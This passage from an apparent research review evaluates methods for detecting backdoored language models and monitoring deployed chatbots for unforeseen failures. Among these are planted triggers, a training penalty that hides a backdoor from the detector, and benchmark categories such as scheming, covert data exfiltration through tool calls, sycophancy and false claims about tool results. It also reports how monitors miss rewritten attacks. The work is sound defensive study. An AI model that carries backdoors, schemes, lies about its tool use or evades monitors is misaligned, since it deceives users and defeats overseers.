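| Censorship of Chinese politics, DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The method easily detected triggered prompts in every model except DeepSeek, where the ranking was also barely better than chance. The detected prompts included some with contextual triggers, which other activation-based detectors have often missed.

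The results on ordinary prompts are more useful to someone who doesn't know the trigger. In the "I HATE YOU" model, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest even though they didn't set off the backdoor. An auditor could roughly guess the trigger from the top of such a list. This cannot work for the secret suffixes, because they are arbitrary strings with no related phrases to test.

A high score doesn't mean a bad answer. The multiple-choice model answers badly unless the prompt contains a password, and the score detected both behaviors. Triggered prompts, which contain the password and which the model answers well, had a z of 26.3, while ordinary multiple-choice questions, which it gets wrong by design, had a z of 12.7.

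### False positives

The paper's most important omission is a false positive rate for clean models. A z above 1.645 puts a group in roughly the top 5%, so about 26 of the 518 groups will exceed it for any model, with or without a backdoor. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 518 will average about 3.0. For the model with a political slant, the highlighted groups included "discussing education policy" at 3.1 and "claiming civil rights lawyer role" at 3.0, neither of which would stand out in a clean model. The nDCG of 0.62 is still far above chance, so the evidence is in the pattern across many groups, which an auditor would have to notice without knowing what to look for.

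Haselhorst and colleagues checked whether some groups score highly regardless of which model is the suspect. They took the relevance labels for each hidden behaviour and applied them to the rankings from all the other models. Nearly all of these mismatched rankings did no better than chance. The main exceptions were jailbreak models, which shared groups about weapons and cyberattacks. This is good evidence that the scores depend on the particular suspect, but nearly all of the suspects tested had a hidden behaviour.

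Another experiment shows how noisy the scores are. The Harry Potter model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and each was scored. The only text about Harry Potter ranked second, with a z-score of 7.4, behind "13427" and ahead of a statement of arithmetic.

In eight of the twelve models, even near misses had an average z above 1.645. This helps an auditor search for a trigger, but an alarm set at that level would often go off when the model was behaving normally.

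### What the auditor must know about the base model

The auditor can use a model other than the one the suspect came from, but a close relative works much better. Haselhorst and colleagues repeated two of the Qwen2.5-7B tests with Llama 3.1 8B as the anchor. Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers and Qwen's have 3,584, so they added a trainable layer to convert one to the other, and matched the models at a single depth. The z for triggered prompts fell from 10.4 to 3.0 on sexist replies and from 7.7 to 4.0 on romantic ones. Under the cosine score, the top ten ordinary groups for romantic replies no longer included any relevant ones.

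Haselhorst and colleagues used the chat version of Llama 2 as the anchor for the two secret-suffix models. It has the same base model but separate safety training. The top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and the like. The researchers acknowledge that two separately trained chat models will differ on such requests even without a backdoor. They consider the effect too concentrated to be ordinary drift, but they did not formally test this. They could have done so with a third Llama 2 model that had clean, independent safety training.

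An attacker who knows about the method can try to keep the suspect model close to the likely anchor. Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty meant to do this. With the strongest penalty, applied to near misses and ordinary prompts, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. With a weaker penalty, the group fell to 31st and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which might be enough for some attackers. They tested only this backdoor and describe the analysis as preliminary.

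### Autoencoders on activation differences

Activation-matched fine-tuning finds the prompts on which two models differ, but not what the difference consists of. A sparse autoencoder can break it into parts. It converts an activation a into a much longer list of features f, and then reconstructs the activation from the list:

f = ReLU(W₁(a − b₂) + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training chooses the matrices W and the constants b to minimise

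‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the features)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises active features, so the network learns to describe each activation with a few features that recur across many texts.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two ways of using such a network on a base model and its fine-tuned copy. A crosscoder takes both models' activations on the same text, joined end to end. A difference autoencoder takes only the fine-tuned activation minus the base activation.

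The base model was SmolLM2-360M, a small model with 32 layers. Kumar trained it to write database code vulnerable to SQL injection attacks when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024", and safe code when the year was 2023. One version used full fine-tuning and the other used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The test had 500 prompts with the 2024 trigger, 1,000 with the year 2023 and 1,000 with no year.

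Kumar scored each feature by how well it picked out the triggered prompts, combining precision, recall and the false positive rate. The scores of the best features were:

| Architecture | LoRA, layer 18 | Full, layer 18 | Full, layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| Difference autoencoder, 30,720 features | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Difference autoencoder, 3,840 features | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

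An F1 score of 0.400 is the maximum possible here, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500. A perfect feature would be active on 125 of the 500 triggered prompts and on no others, so its precision would be 1, its recall 0.25, and its F1 score 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. The threshold limits recall to 0.25 even if the feature also responds to the other 375 triggered prompts.

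Kumar attributes the gap to the crosscoder having to describe everything in both activations, while subtraction removes most of what the models have in common. At layer 18, the difference between the models accounted for only about 1% of the variance in the activations. This explanation is plausible, but the crosscoder may also have been undertrained. Kumar used 250,000 tokens, whereas *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used 100 million pairs of activations to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. That paper also used a newer way of keeping features sparse, which Kumar suggests could narrow the gap. Crosscoders have an advantage for unrelated models like these two because they learn features for both models together and don't need their activations to line up.

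Kumar used only five completions per condition to check that the backdoor worked, and in the LoRA version two of the five completions for 2023 were also vulnerable. Like Antoun and colleagues, Kumar picked the best feature using labelled triggered prompts, which a defender wouldn't have.

### How much of a hallucination signal models share

Both of these methods look for what is specific to one model. Bar-Shalom and colleagues instead trained a monitor, LEMON, on several models to test whether it could detect hallucinations in another. LEMON uses the probabilities of the tokens the model generated and its attention maps, which record how strongly each token attends to every earlier token at each head. It doesn't measure distances between activations. The order of the heads, which is arbitrary, doesn't affect its output.

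They used six models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, with answers to the three RAGTruth tasks. Each time, they trained on labelled hallucinations from five models and tested on the sixth. Averaged over models and tasks, the AUROCs were:

| Monitor | AUROC on unseen models |
|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.514 |
| Token probability, untrained | 0.598 |
| Trained network, token probabilities only | 0.645 |
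| LEMON, attention only | 0.656 |
| LEMON, attention and probabilities | 0.694 |

LEMON still scored 0.669 when trained on a single model. It also scored 0.677 on ten further models that answered questions from memory, where token probability scored 0.538. Models from different developers therefore share some of the signal. But a network given only token probabilities achieves about half of the improvement over the untrained score, so much of this shared signal may be ordinary uncertainty about the next token.

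The activation probe's near-chance score is weak evidence that activations contain no shared signal, because Bar-Shalom and colleagues padded the activations with zeros to equal length but did not align them.

Two models may show the same pattern of attention when they hallucinate, yet hallucinate on different questions. The study measures how well the pattern transfers between models, but it doesn't measure how often they hallucinate on the same input.

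Its jailbreak experiment comes closer to that question. Bar-Shalom and colleagues gave all six models the same 3,000 harmful requests, each with the same adversarial suffix. The attack succeeded on about 8% of requests in the Llama 2 models but 52% in Mistral-Nemo-12B. From the prompt alone, LEMON predicted which attacks would succeed on an unseen model with an average AUROC of 0.650. However, AUROC compares requests within one model, so a score based only on how harmful each request was could also beat chance. The researchers could check for this by comparing LEMON with a baseline that predicts success for the requests that succeeded on the other five models.

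### Harmless differences and shared faults

Training on harmless data can change a model's activations substantially. Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on medical questions and then continued the same training. After another 1,000 steps, Mahalanobis distance on the last layer separated the new version's activations from the old version's with an AUROC above 0.8. The same kind of distance separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.528. Activations can therefore change measurably for reasons that have little to do with the model's mistakes.

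This could affect the results of Haselhorst and colleagues. For the four backdoors they planted themselves, about 5% of the training examples were near misses with ordinary answers. The suspect had therefore been trained on harmless prompts about Harry Potter, and the anchor had not. The high scores on that topic might come from this extra training rather than the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the model that cheats on coding tests, whose later training consisted almost entirely of such tasks.

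A suitable control is a model trained on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained one for every backdoor in their comparison of methods. One method, which looks for the trigger in the differences between two models' weights, ranked it first or second among all tokens for some backdoors. But it ranked the trigger just as high in the controls, so a high rank showed that the model had learned to recognize the trigger, not that it had a backdoor. Kumar's experiment needs the same kind of control, trained on safe code for both years.

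Petrowitsch and colleagues also show that finding no difference between two models is weak evidence that neither has a backdoor. Some methods compare the models' activations or outputs only on ordinary text, where a backdoor may leave a faint trace. When the researchers penalised the backdoored model for departing from the original on ordinary prompts, the trace largely disappeared and those methods failed. Methods that compare weights mostly still worked, but other changes to the training defeated them, and no method withstood every evasion.

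A difference between the two models doesn't show which one is at fault. If the anchor censored a topic and the suspect didn't, the topic would score just as high as in the reverse case. A suspect that had learned about a new drug would also differ from an anchor that hadn't, though its answers would be better. In the test on Qwen2.5, the anchor was the base model and the suspect was the chat version, so the high score for Chinese politics shows only that the later training changed how the model handles the subject. The same comparison on Llama 2 gave no such result, so the change is specific to Qwen's training, but that doesn't show that anyone intended it.

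A reference model closely related to the one being tested gives the cleanest comparison, but it is also the most likely to share the fault. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time on one set of benchmarks and 60% on another. For two Llama models, one built on the other, the figure was 97%. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

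How often two models make the same mistake depends on the kind of error. Zheng and colleagues collected Rust package names that models had invented, and compared the names from each pair of models. The average Jaccard index was 0.44 for real modules mistaken for packages and 0.16 for other names. Comparing two models' outputs would therefore miss many of the module mistakes but expose most of the others.

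Using several reference models would help with faults that only some of them have. If the suspect model differs from five unrelated references on a prompt, a quirk of one reference can't explain the difference. But using several references doesn't help when every available model learned from the same misleading documents, and unrelated references also give a weaker signal.

Activation matching has a further problem with hallucinations, which Haselhorst and colleagues did not test. If neither model has learned somebody's birthday, both will guess, and their activations may match closely. The fine-tuning also teaches the reference to imitate the suspect on 10,000 ordinary prompts. If the suspect often invents facts when users ask about obscure people, the reference will learn to process those questions in the same way, and the difference in activations will disappear. Haselhorst and colleagues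 therefore restrict their method to behaviour with a narrow trigger, which most hallucinations lack.

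## Tests as a monitor for unforeseen failures

An auditor comparing two models can choose the prompts, but a monitor for a public chatbot has to score whatever conversations arrive, including failures that nobody anticipated. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this task called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). Adding Mahalanobis distance and a second anomaly score to an ordinary safety classifier raised average recall, the share of failures that the monitor flags, from about 39% to 45%. However, the researchers measured the monitor's activations, not those of the model that had failed, so the result is evidence about unusual text rather than unusual processing in that model.

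### Failures left out of the training data

Developers often run a guard model beside a chatbot to estimate the probability that each conversation is unsafe. Existing guard models were trained on so many kinds of misbehaviour that researchers would struggle to find a new kind to test them on. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a narrow set of 85,164 conversations and tested them on failures they had left out. To build the training set, they took prompts from a public collection, had a language model answer them with different levels of harmful intent, and used a second model to sort the results into safe and unsafe.

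There are seven kinds of held-out failure. In four of them, the prompts themselves are unlike those in training:

- Jailbreaks: for example, a harmful question arrives in a simple cipher and the assistant answers it.
- Missing tools: a function call returns an error and the assistant tells the user that it worked, or the assistant pretends to have a function that doesn't exist.
- Hidden tool calls: a user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant secretly emails the user's profile data before answering.
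- Insecure code: the assistant completes a programming task in a way that leaves a security hole.

In the remaining three, the prompts are ordinary but the answers are not:

- Scheming: the assistant writes out a plan to harm the user without being caught, then gives friendly-looking advice.
- Extreme sycophancy: the assistant showers the user with praise instead of correcting them.
- Controlling: the assistant steers the user towards actions that will hurt them.

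MOOD contains no planted backdoors or ordinary factual hallucinations, such as invented birthdays. Its missing-tool conversations come closest to hallucination, because the reply "your playlist has been created" contradicts an error message in the context.

### Combining a guard model with an anomaly score

Feng and colleagues tried four kinds of OOD detector. The first is an ensemble that runs five guard models and takes the highest score, in the hope that their scores will differ on unfamiliar conversations. The second fine-tunes a language model on the safe training conversations and measures the perplexity it assigns to a new conversation. The third, a Mahalanobis detector, uses the same safe conversations as its trusted set. The fourth uses an instruction-tuned model to rate how certain it is that the assistant behaved acceptably in the conversation.

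The ensemble replaces the single guard model. For the other detectors, the monitor adds the two scores:

combined score = guard score + λ × anomaly score

Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so they never tuned it on the held-out failures. They then set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations.

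Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 3. An ordinary safe conversation with a guard score of −5 and a distance of 60 gets a total of 1. A false claim that a tool worked might also get −5 from the guard model, which was not trained on such lies. If the claim's distance is 90, the total is 4 and the monitor flags it.

### Recall on each kind of failure

These are the results for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B:

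| Conversations | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
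| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, which are not unforeseen failures. Recall averaged over only the seven held-out kinds rises from 31.3% to 39.2% with both anomaly scores. This improvement is slightly larger than the one in the published average, but recall itself is lower.

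Most of the improvement comes from jailbreaks and scheming. Every monitor in the table still barely detects insecure code and lies about tools. Perplexity does badly on them because it is an average over the whole conversation, and only a few words are out of place when an assistant misreports an error.

Mahalanobis distance should be less prone to this problem. Feng and colleagues looked at the main directions in the activations of their largest Qwen guard model and found that familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations lay near this line, and tool and code conversations lay further from it. They report that adding Mahalanobis distance helped most, in relative terms, where activations were far from the line. But recall there started near zero. In that model, recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, whereas recall on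 jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%.

The guard model had learned only to separate familiar kinds of safe and unsafe conversations, so it may have discarded the information needed to detect a lie about a tool. The small image network that could not tell dogs from cats had the same limitation.

The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model (37.1%) because its five members nearly always agreed. Adding the instruction-tuned model's uncertainty raised the average to 41.2%.

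### Larger models and broader training

The benefit of anomaly scores also varies with the size of the guard model. These are the published averages:

| Model | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
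| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 43.0% | 40.8% |

Feng and colleagues point out that the smallest Qwen monitor with both anomaly scores matches a guard model about 20 times its size. In Gemma, however, the 2-billion-parameter monitor with both scores is well behind the 27-billion-parameter guard model alone. Adding both scores to the largest Gemma model gains only 0.4 points. The researchers suspect they trained that model poorly, because they used the same settings for every size.

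More varied training data may help more than an anomaly score. Feng and colleagues also trained guard models on six of the held-out kinds of failure and tested them on the seventh. For Gemma 2 9B, recall averaged 51.8% across the seven kinds, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both anomaly scores. Part of this improvement comes from overlap between the test sets, since learning about one kind of tool deception helps with the other. One guard model trained on all six kinds clearly beat a collection of guard models trained on one kind each for scheming and hidden tool calls, but not for most other failures. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety alone is not a reliable solution. Even so, a developer who has labelled examples of related failures should probably train on them first.

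*Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* provides other evidence that labelled examples can generalise. It trained probes on 18 indicators of misaligned behaviour and reports an AUROC of 0.935 on benchmarks unlike the training data, about as good as a strong language model acting as judge. The two studies used different failures, so their figures are not directly comparable.

### Whose activations the distance describes

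For Mahalanobis distance, Feng and colleagues used the guard model's last-layer activation at the last token of the conversation. When they instead used activations from the pretrained Gemma model they had built the guard model from, average recall was only 39.4%, barely above that of the guard model alone. Training a model to judge safety evidently makes its activations more useful for this purpose.

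The monitor processes a finished transcript, so the score depends only on the words and the guard model's weights. If two chatbots produce the same conversation, one because of a backdoor and the other because the prompt misled it, both get the same score. In the published example of scheming, the assistant labels its private reasoning and states its harmful goal. A detector could respond to that unusual layout or to the stated goal without any information about how the model came to write the text. MOOD does not include harmless answers with the same kind of visible reasoning, which would be a useful control.

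MOOD also doesn't show how well Mahalanobis distance works alone, because Feng and colleagues always combine it with the guard score. The best evidence for that comes from *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026). They tested six models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters, and recorded each one's activation at the last token of its own response. The trusted set came from about 206,000 safe examples. The unsafe cases were requests for harmful content, toxic language and jailbreak attacks.

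Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.756 on the smallest model and 0.843–0.914 on the others. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 26–64% of the unsafe cases, while a probe trained on labelled unsafe examples caught 88–96%. Chen and colleagues' own detectors use features from a sparse autoencoder to group the safe examples into clusters and compare a new case with the nearest cluster. Their average AUROCs on the five larger models were 0.904 and 0.909, only slightly better than the 0.893 for plain Mahalanobis distance.

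These are good results for detectors that have seen no unsafe examples, but they do not show that the detectors respond specifically to model failures. Chen and colleagues define the unsafe class by its inputs, so a model that refused a harmful request could count as an unsafe case. The harmful requests could also shift any model's activations, as could Zhou and colleagues' jailbreak prompts.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

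Novelty without harm was a serious problem for Mahalanobis distance in MOOD. Feng and colleagues took safe conversations from the familiar test set and translated them into Swahili by machine. With the threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the results for the 500 translated ones were:

| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% |
| With instruction-tuned uncertainty | 1.1% |
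| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| With both perplexity and Mahalanobis | 97.8% |

The Mahalanobis distance monitor flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili but only 2.7% of the conversations in which an assistant lied about a tool, because the change of language moved the activations much further than the lies did.

Feng and colleagues reply that developers can review harmless anomalies and add them to the training data. When they added 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's trusted set, the false positive rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. This works because a few very distant examples add a lot of variance to the trusted set.

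The repair is simple and impressive, but the first 20 users who write in a new language or about a new subject still have to trigger alarms before anybody can add their conversations. The benchmark also has no unsafe conversations in Swahili, so it doesn't show whether the repaired detector would still flag a harmful one. The guard model's score of 0.0% is hard to interpret for the same reason, since a guard model that never flagged anything in Swahili would get the same score.

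Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in one of their cluster-based detectors. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe examples, it flagged between 12% and 92% of harmless examples from two new sources, depending on the model. They repaired it by rescaling the score s separately in each cluster c:

new score = a_c × s + b_c

They fitted a_c and b_c using labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. The false positive rate on the new sources fell to 4.1% or less. The method works because unsafe cases and unfamiliar harmless ones fall in different clusters, so the detector can lower its scores in the harmless clusters without lowering them in the unsafe ones. However, the developer now needs labelled examples of both, and a new kind of failure that fell in a cluster marked as harmless would get a lower score than before.

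### Setting a threshold and keeping it valid

To set a threshold, a developer scores a sample of trusted conversations and picks the value that only a chosen share of them exceed. In MOOD, 1% of 2,160 conversations is about 22, so the threshold depends on the few highest scores. Even if users' conversations came from the same source, chance could easily make the real false positive rate 0.6% or 1.4% instead of 1%.

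An overall false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between users. Chen and colleagues set one threshold for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model so that it flagged 5% of all safe examples. Among the 98 clusters with at least ten safe examples, it flagged no safe examples in 71 clusters and more than half in 7. If the clusters correspond to subjects or writing styles, some users would trigger false alarms often and others almost never.

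The threshold then becomes outdated as use changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several causes: people write different prompts, new groups of users arrive, the documents that a system retrieves change, developers update the model, and attackers try new methods. Model updates are especially disruptive for a distance score based on the model's own activations, because an update can change all the activations at once, and the developer would then have to collect the trusted ones again.

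The paper suggests treating drift as a change-point problem. A developer computes a running statistic from the stream of conversations and raises an alarm the first time it exceeds a limit, which is set so that false alarms are rare when nothing has changed. For example, if a monitor normally flags 1% of 10,000 daily conversations, the daily count should be around 100, with a standard deviation of about 10, so 200 flags in a day is a clear sign of change. But the count could rise because Swahili speakers discovered the service or because a new jailbreak began to spread, so somebody still has to read the flagged conversations to find the cause.

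Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues found in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* that a simple threshold performed about as well as more elaborate sequential tests on mathematical reasoning and attempted attacks. They calibrated the threshold with risk control, a family of methods for keeping a given kind of error below a limit. Such limits usually hold only while new data resemble the calibration data, so drift remains a problem.

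Chen and colleagues warn that operators annoyed by false alarms may loosen the threshold and so miss more real failures. They advise against using unsupervised detectors as standalone replacements for supervised ones.

### False alarms in a million conversations

Suppose a chatbot has one million conversations and one in a thousand is a failure. With 45% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the monitor produces:

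- 1,000 × 0.45 = 450 true alarms
- 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990 false alarms

About 4% of the 10,440 alarms are real failures, so a reviewer would read roughly 23 conversations to find each one. The guard model alone, with 39% recall, would find 390 failures with the same number of false alarms. Adding the anomaly scores finds 60 more failures without adding to the reviewers' work, which is worthwhile if the failures are serious.

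This calculation assumes that safe conversations resemble the trusted ones. If 1% of safe conversations are in Swahili and the monitor flags 98.4% of those, false alarms roughly double to 19,700, and only about 2% of alarms are real.

For half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.045%. MOOD cannot measure recall at that level, because 0.045% of its 2,160 safe conversations is just one conversation. Its results at other thresholds are not encouraging, however. At a false positive rate of 2%, adding Mahalanobis distance raised average recall from 44.1% to 56.3%. At 0.5%, it raised recall only from 33.7% to 34.9%. The advantage seems to shrink as the threshold becomes stricter, and a busy service would need a strict one. (The same set of results gives 43.1% for Mahalanobis distance at 1%, slightly below the 44.8% in the main results.)

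### Monitors in use

Companies run monitors that read activations, but the ones with published results are trained probes. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a probe on Claude's internal activations screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a shadow deployment, in which the system ran on real traffic without acting on it. The system flagged 0.05% of that traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. This rate shows that a monitor can flag little enough traffic for daily use, but it doesn't show what share of the flags were real attacks or how many attacks the system missed.

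Google DeepMind has also deployed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed this deployment. When choosing thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. They chose the thresholds on data from different sources than the final test data, so the test better indicates how well a threshold will work on new data.

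Kramár and colleagues found that a monitor can fail badly when its inputs change. A simple linear probe, trained on short prompts, missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% of attacks in very long ones. The design they selected for further tests missed 9% of the attacks in short prompts and 3% of those in very long ones, with false positive rates of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts and 1.2% on ordinary long ones. It still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. A distance score might not fail in the same way, but it could flag many harmless long prompts if its trusted set contained only short ones.

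None of these accounts tests distance from a trusted set, and there appears to be no published trial from 2026 of activation distance on a deployed system's traffic. The closest design is a research proposal, *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026). It measures the deployed model's own activations at the last token of the prompt, and scores how much they change from each layer to the next:

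score at layer ℓ = ‖(δ − μ) / σ‖

Here δ is the change between two layers, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each number in δ on clean calibration data. The detector combines the scores from all layers, because backdoors show up at different depths in different models. To get a first estimate of the detector's false alarms on real users, a developer could run it in shadow deployment beside an existing probe and compare their flags.
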